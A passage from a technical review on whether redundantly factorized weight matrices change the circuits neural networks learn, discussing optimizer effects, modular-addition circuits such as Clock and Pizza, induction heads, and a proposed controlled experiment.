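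*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* compared the matrices that Adam and gradient descent learned from satellite and aerial image data at equal training loss. As Adam's learning rate shrank, the distance between its matrices and those from gradient descent levelled off at hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates. A poorly chosen learning rate therefore could not explain the difference between the optimizers.

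Weight decay is harder to match, because under gradient descent its pull on a mode with singular value σ is λσ in a single matrix but λ in two balanced factors. These agree at σ = 1 but differ twentyfold at σ = 0.05, so retuning λ can't make them equal for all modes. One solution is to compare the models without decay, then add the nuclear-norm penalty directly to the single matrix and ordinary decay to the factors. AdamW needs a joint search over the learning rate and λ, since its decay per step is their product.

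The optimizer also changes how weight decay affects the factors. Under sign descent with AdamW-style decay, the loss gradient moves each factor at speed 1, however small the remaining error, while decay shrinks it at speed λ times its size. With λ = 0.1, decay is the weaker of the two for any factor smaller than 10, so a mode with a target of 0.05 survives, whereas gradient descent would remove it. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) likewise find in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* that, for elementwise products, this form of decay needs more factors to produce sparse weights. The calculation with λ = 0.1 ignores minibatch noise, which strengthens the relative effect of decay by making Adam's steps shrink when the average gradient is small.

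The unfactored model should start from the product of the factored model's initial weights, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments with MobileNet. Matching only the variance of the entries is not enough, because the singular values of a product of two random matrices are more unequal than those of one random matrix. Researchers should also report how balanced the factors are and, for Adam, repeat the run with several random rotations between the factors. Any effect attributed to factorization should exceed the differences among these rotated runs.

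## Whether factorization changes the circuit a network learns

A circuit is a part of a trained network, such as a group of neurons or attention heads, that carries out a computation a person can describe step by step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a research programme that described networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) complain in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the term covers anything from a few neurons to nearly a whole network, so researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether two circuits are the same.

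A fairly strict standard is useful for factorization, under which two networks have different circuits if one relies on an intermediate quantity that no invertible linear map can recover from the other's intermediate quantities. A different choice of coordinates for the same quantities therefore does not count. Different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is further evidence of different circuits, because circuits that agree on the training task often fail on different inputs.

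### Comparing products instead of factors

Suppose an attention head gives one token the query (2, 1) and another token the key (1, 3), for a score of 5. If we multiply W_Q by the matrix Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and W_K by the transpose of Q's inverse, the query becomes (3, 1) and the key becomes (1, 2). This score and all others stay the same because Q and its inverse cancel in the product W_KᵀW_Q. Someone who inspected only W_Q might wrongly conclude that its first row had learned a new feature.

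The product has no such ambiguity. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) multiply W_KᵀW_Q by the embeddings on both sides, so each entry of the result is the score one token or position gives another. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) also define attention with separate matrices but analyse it through the query-key and output-value products.

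A nonlinearity limits this freedom. In general, the only changes of coordinates that pass through a layer of ReLU units are reordering the units and rescaling each one by a positive number. For an embedding followed by a ReLU layer, researchers should therefore compare the whole map from input symbols to the units' inputs.

### How networks add on a circle

Modular addition is a good test case because researchers know its circuits in detail. Small networks usually learn to place the numbers on circles. With modulus 5 and frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their angles add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2, and 3 + 4 = 7 does leave remainder 2 when divided by 5.

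The network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(72° · (a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. Frequency 2 doubles all the angles. The table shows the scores for 3 + 4.

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency would be enough here, but with modulus 59 the runner-up at a single frequency scores 0.994, nearly as high as the right answer. Adding frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the rest.

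Computing the cosine of a sum is hard because the first layer can only add separate contributions from a and b. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives weights that do it. Let x, y and z be the angles of a, b and c at a neuron's frequency. The neuron's input is cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ shift the waves. If the neuron squares its input, one of the resulting terms is cos(x + y + φ + ψ). Multiplying this term by an output weight of cos(z + φ + ψ) gives ½cos(x + y − z) plus a term that depends on the phases. With many neurons and random phases, everything that depends on the phases cancels, leaving only the useful score from the cos(x + y − z) terms. Gromov found that networks trained by gradient descent approximately satisfy the same relation between phases.

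Some networks add the vectors for a and b before the first layer, which forces φ = ψ in every neuron. Not all of the unwanted terms then cancel. Averaging over phases gives

cos(x + y − z) · cos²((x − y)/2)

The right answer still scores highest, but the frequency has little influence when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of its circle.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a modest change in architecture can change which procedure a network learns for this task. They compared small transformers that use learned attention with ones that use constant attention, which averages the vectors of the two numbers.

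In the Clock procedure, which has been attributed to learned attention, the attention layer multiplies the two embeddings to produce a point at the angle x + y. In the Pizza procedure, the network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point in the direction (x + y)/2, and the later layers double that angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the Pizza score is |cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z), whereas the Clock score does not depend on x − y.

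Both procedures can answer every question correctly, but they differ in the scores they produce. With modulus 59, the Pizza factor for the numbers 0 and 29 is 0.03 at frequency 1, where they are nearly opposite, and 0.999 at frequency 2. A Pizza network therefore has to rely on different frequencies for different pairs.

Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) replied in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained hundreds of networks with modulus 59 and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. They also examined the original Clock and Pizza models from Zhong and colleagues' public repository. In both models, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs. Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs formed the same disc, which is the shape that adding two points on a circle produces. The Clock model's activity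 also depended on a − b, which was supposed to distinguish Pizza models.

They then compared where neurons respond most strongly across many training runs. By their measure, networks with learned and constant attention were 0.024 apart, while a plain network that adds the embeddings was 0.10 to 0.12 away from either. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Because their evidence includes the models that motivated the distinction, it is hard to defend the claim that Clock and Pizza are the circuits of the two attention architectures.

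Architecture still makes a difference. In the same study, one network receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its neurons can have different phases for a and b, and each frequency forms a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

They differ by the standard above because the projection loses information. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs (0, 6) and (3, 9) both map to the centre of the disc, although their sums are 6 and 0. On the torus, the two pairs map to different points.

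### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues look for what the circuits have in common at a more abstract level. The Chinese Remainder Theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. They argue that networks do something similar, with approximate classes in place of exact remainders. Each frequency picks out a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the only one in every set.

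This requires few frequencies. Their approximate analysis implies that with modulus 59, five random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead of 0.78, where each frequency contributes at most 1. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, across moduli from single digits into the thousands. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings.

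The measurements are convincing, but whether the networks share one algorithm depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about approximate classes applies to any neuron with a wave-shaped response. They compare the situation to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm however a programmer stores the queue. That definition is reasonable but too coarse for judging whether factorization changes the circuit, because a network could change its frequencies, phases and internal dimensions and still count as running the same algorithm.

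The waves can also differ in shape. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons and modulus 97, and found input weights that look like square waves, jumping between a positive and a negative level. Across 15 random seeds, the phases still obeyed Gromov's relation almost perfectly. An ideal square-wave neuron with no bias is active only if both a and b fall in the positive half of its wave, whereas a cosine neuron gives a graded response.

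Swaroop links the square waves to the activation function. In hand-built networks with 64 neurons, square input waves gave higher accuracy than cosines with ReLU (44% against 37%) but lower accuracy with squaring (80% against 96%). ReLU can't be the whole explanation, because *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost perfect cosines in ReLU networks. Those networks added numbers modulo 23, had 512 neurons and used the same input weights for both numbers. They were also trained on every pair, while Swaroop trained on 30% of pairs.

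These comparisons vary the attention, the way the two numbers enter the network, the activation function or the training setup. Some of these changes also alter which functions the network can compute. The results show that the details of a modular-addition circuit depend on design choices, so it is plausible that redundant factorization affects them too, but none of these comparisons tests this.

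### The nearest direct tests

One experiment by McCracken and colleagues comes close to testing whether factorization changes the circuit a network learns. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on moduli from 59 to 66, using either one-hot inputs or a trainable embedding of width 128. Both kinds of network had the same learning rate, penalty on squared weights and share of training pairs. The one-hot networks learned about as many frequencies as exist at these moduli (29 to 33), while the networks with an embedding learned far fewer.

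The embedding is a redundant factor here because it is wider than every modulus tested. The first layer has one block of weights for a and another for b, and both multiply the same embedding. Stacking the two results gives a matrix with one column per number, which is the product of the stacked weights and the embedding.

McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the number of frequencies falls. A bias toward low rank, strengthened by weight decay on the factors, is an obvious candidate explanation. Each frequency needs two modes of the stacked matrix, so 29 frequencies need 58 modes, while five need only ten.

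This explanation calls for caution. Adding a second hidden layer with a ReLU also reduced the number of frequencies, even though that is not a linear factorization. The two kinds of network also started from different functions, and sharing a learning rate does not make their training comparable. If the effect persists under better controls, it would be a change in the circuit by the strict standard, because a network with five frequencies lacks quantities that a network with 29 has, but by the abstract standard both networks would still be running the same algorithm.

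The closest test for attention is Vashisht and Ramaswamy's four-way comparison of merged and separate matrices. They found different attention patterns, but their task needed only one layer, so the result does not show that factorization changes a multi-step circuit.

Induction heads are a better-known multi-step circuit. If a prompt contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the circuit predicts B. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next one. A head in the second layer then attends to the token whose predecessor matches the current token.

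Muşat and colleagues found this circuit in a standard two-layer attention model with separate query, key, value and output matrices. It also appeared in their simplified model, which merges query and key and has no value or output matrices. Only three of the 19 numbers that describe the simplified model's trained weights mattered, and they correspond to the steps of an induction head.

So neither form prevents the circuit from arising. The comparison is weak evidence about finer differences, because the two models also had different losses, position embeddings and ways of storing intermediate results. Both tasks also nearly require an induction head, so factorization could have little effect on which circuit the models learned.

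Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, report that a model with extra matrices learned differently from their simplified model but ended up similar to it. The simplified model leaves out the first layer's query and key matrices and fixes that layer's value matrix at the identity. When they restored all three matrices, the model at first attended to the wrong set of earlier tokens, then switched to the right set as the loss fell sharply. After training, the query and key matrices were near zero and the value matrix was near a multiple of the identity. But this run also dropped the separate training stages used for the simplified model, so the extra matrices may not have caused the early attention to the wrong tokens.

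No published experiment appears to change only the factorization, match everything else and then work out the full circuit on both sides.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Modular addition with one-hot inputs would be a good place to start, because Gromov's networks learned it with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The test could run as follows:

1. Build a network with a redundant embedding, multiply the embedding into the first layer, and give the result to a second network as a single matrix. Both networks then compute the same function before training.
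2. Add a third network with the same starting product but a large embedding whose columns are perpendicular and equally long. Under gradient descent, its first layer learns almost like a single matrix. If the dynamics of the factors cause a change in the circuit, this network should resemble the single-matrix one.
3. Apply the same controls as in a comparison of optimizers, including separately tuned learning rates, and repeat the test with weight decay.
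4. Repeat everything from many random starts. He and colleagues show that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that their initial strength and phase decide the winner. Two networks of the same form can therefore end up with different frequencies, and the effect of factorization has to exceed that variation.
5. Compare the maps from numbers to neuron inputs: which frequencies appear, how the phases relate, how square the waves are and how many dimensions each frequency uses. Then delete one frequency at a time and check whether both networks fail on the same pairs.

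Accuracy alone would be a poor guide to whether a network has learned the circuit. Networks that Swaroop trained with 30% of the labels wrong had most of the circuit in their weights, but they answered only 0.4% of the validation pairs correctly because of everything else they had learned. Replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised their accuracy to 95.8%.

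Ordinary held-out pairs also reveal little about which circuit a network learned, since any working circuit gets them right. A blended input could show that two networks generalize differently even though they agree on all whole numbers. Suppose the first number is half 3 and half 5, represented by two entries of 0.5 in place of the usual single 1. With modulus 59 and Gromov's squaring neurons, a network that uses all 29 frequencies equally would tie between 3 + b and 5 + b, while one that uses only a few low frequencies would score 4 + b highest.

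A similar test for attention would use heads as wide as the model, with all four combinations of merged and separate query-key and output-value matrices. The merged matrices would again start as the products of the separate ones. In Muşat and colleagues' theory, every matrix starts at zero, but separate query and key matrices that started at zero would stay there. After training on an induction task, researchers could compare the products token by token and position by position, then test the networks on longer prompts and on prompts where a repeated token is followed by different tokens.

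The answer matters for interpretability because many theories of how circuits form rely on merged query and key matrices. If paired networks differed no more than repeated runs of the same network, researchers could use merged models to study the circuits that ordinary transformers have at the end of training, at least for similar tasks and wide heads. Narrow heads would still need to be tested separately. If the circuits differed consistently, a circuit found in a merged model would only be a hypothesis about ordinary transformers until someone found it in a model with separate matrices.

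The frequency counts suggest that both forms may use the same wave computation but different numbers of frequencies. An explanation of how the waves combine in one form would then also apply to the other, but claims about how many features a network uses, or how well it works after losing one, would not.
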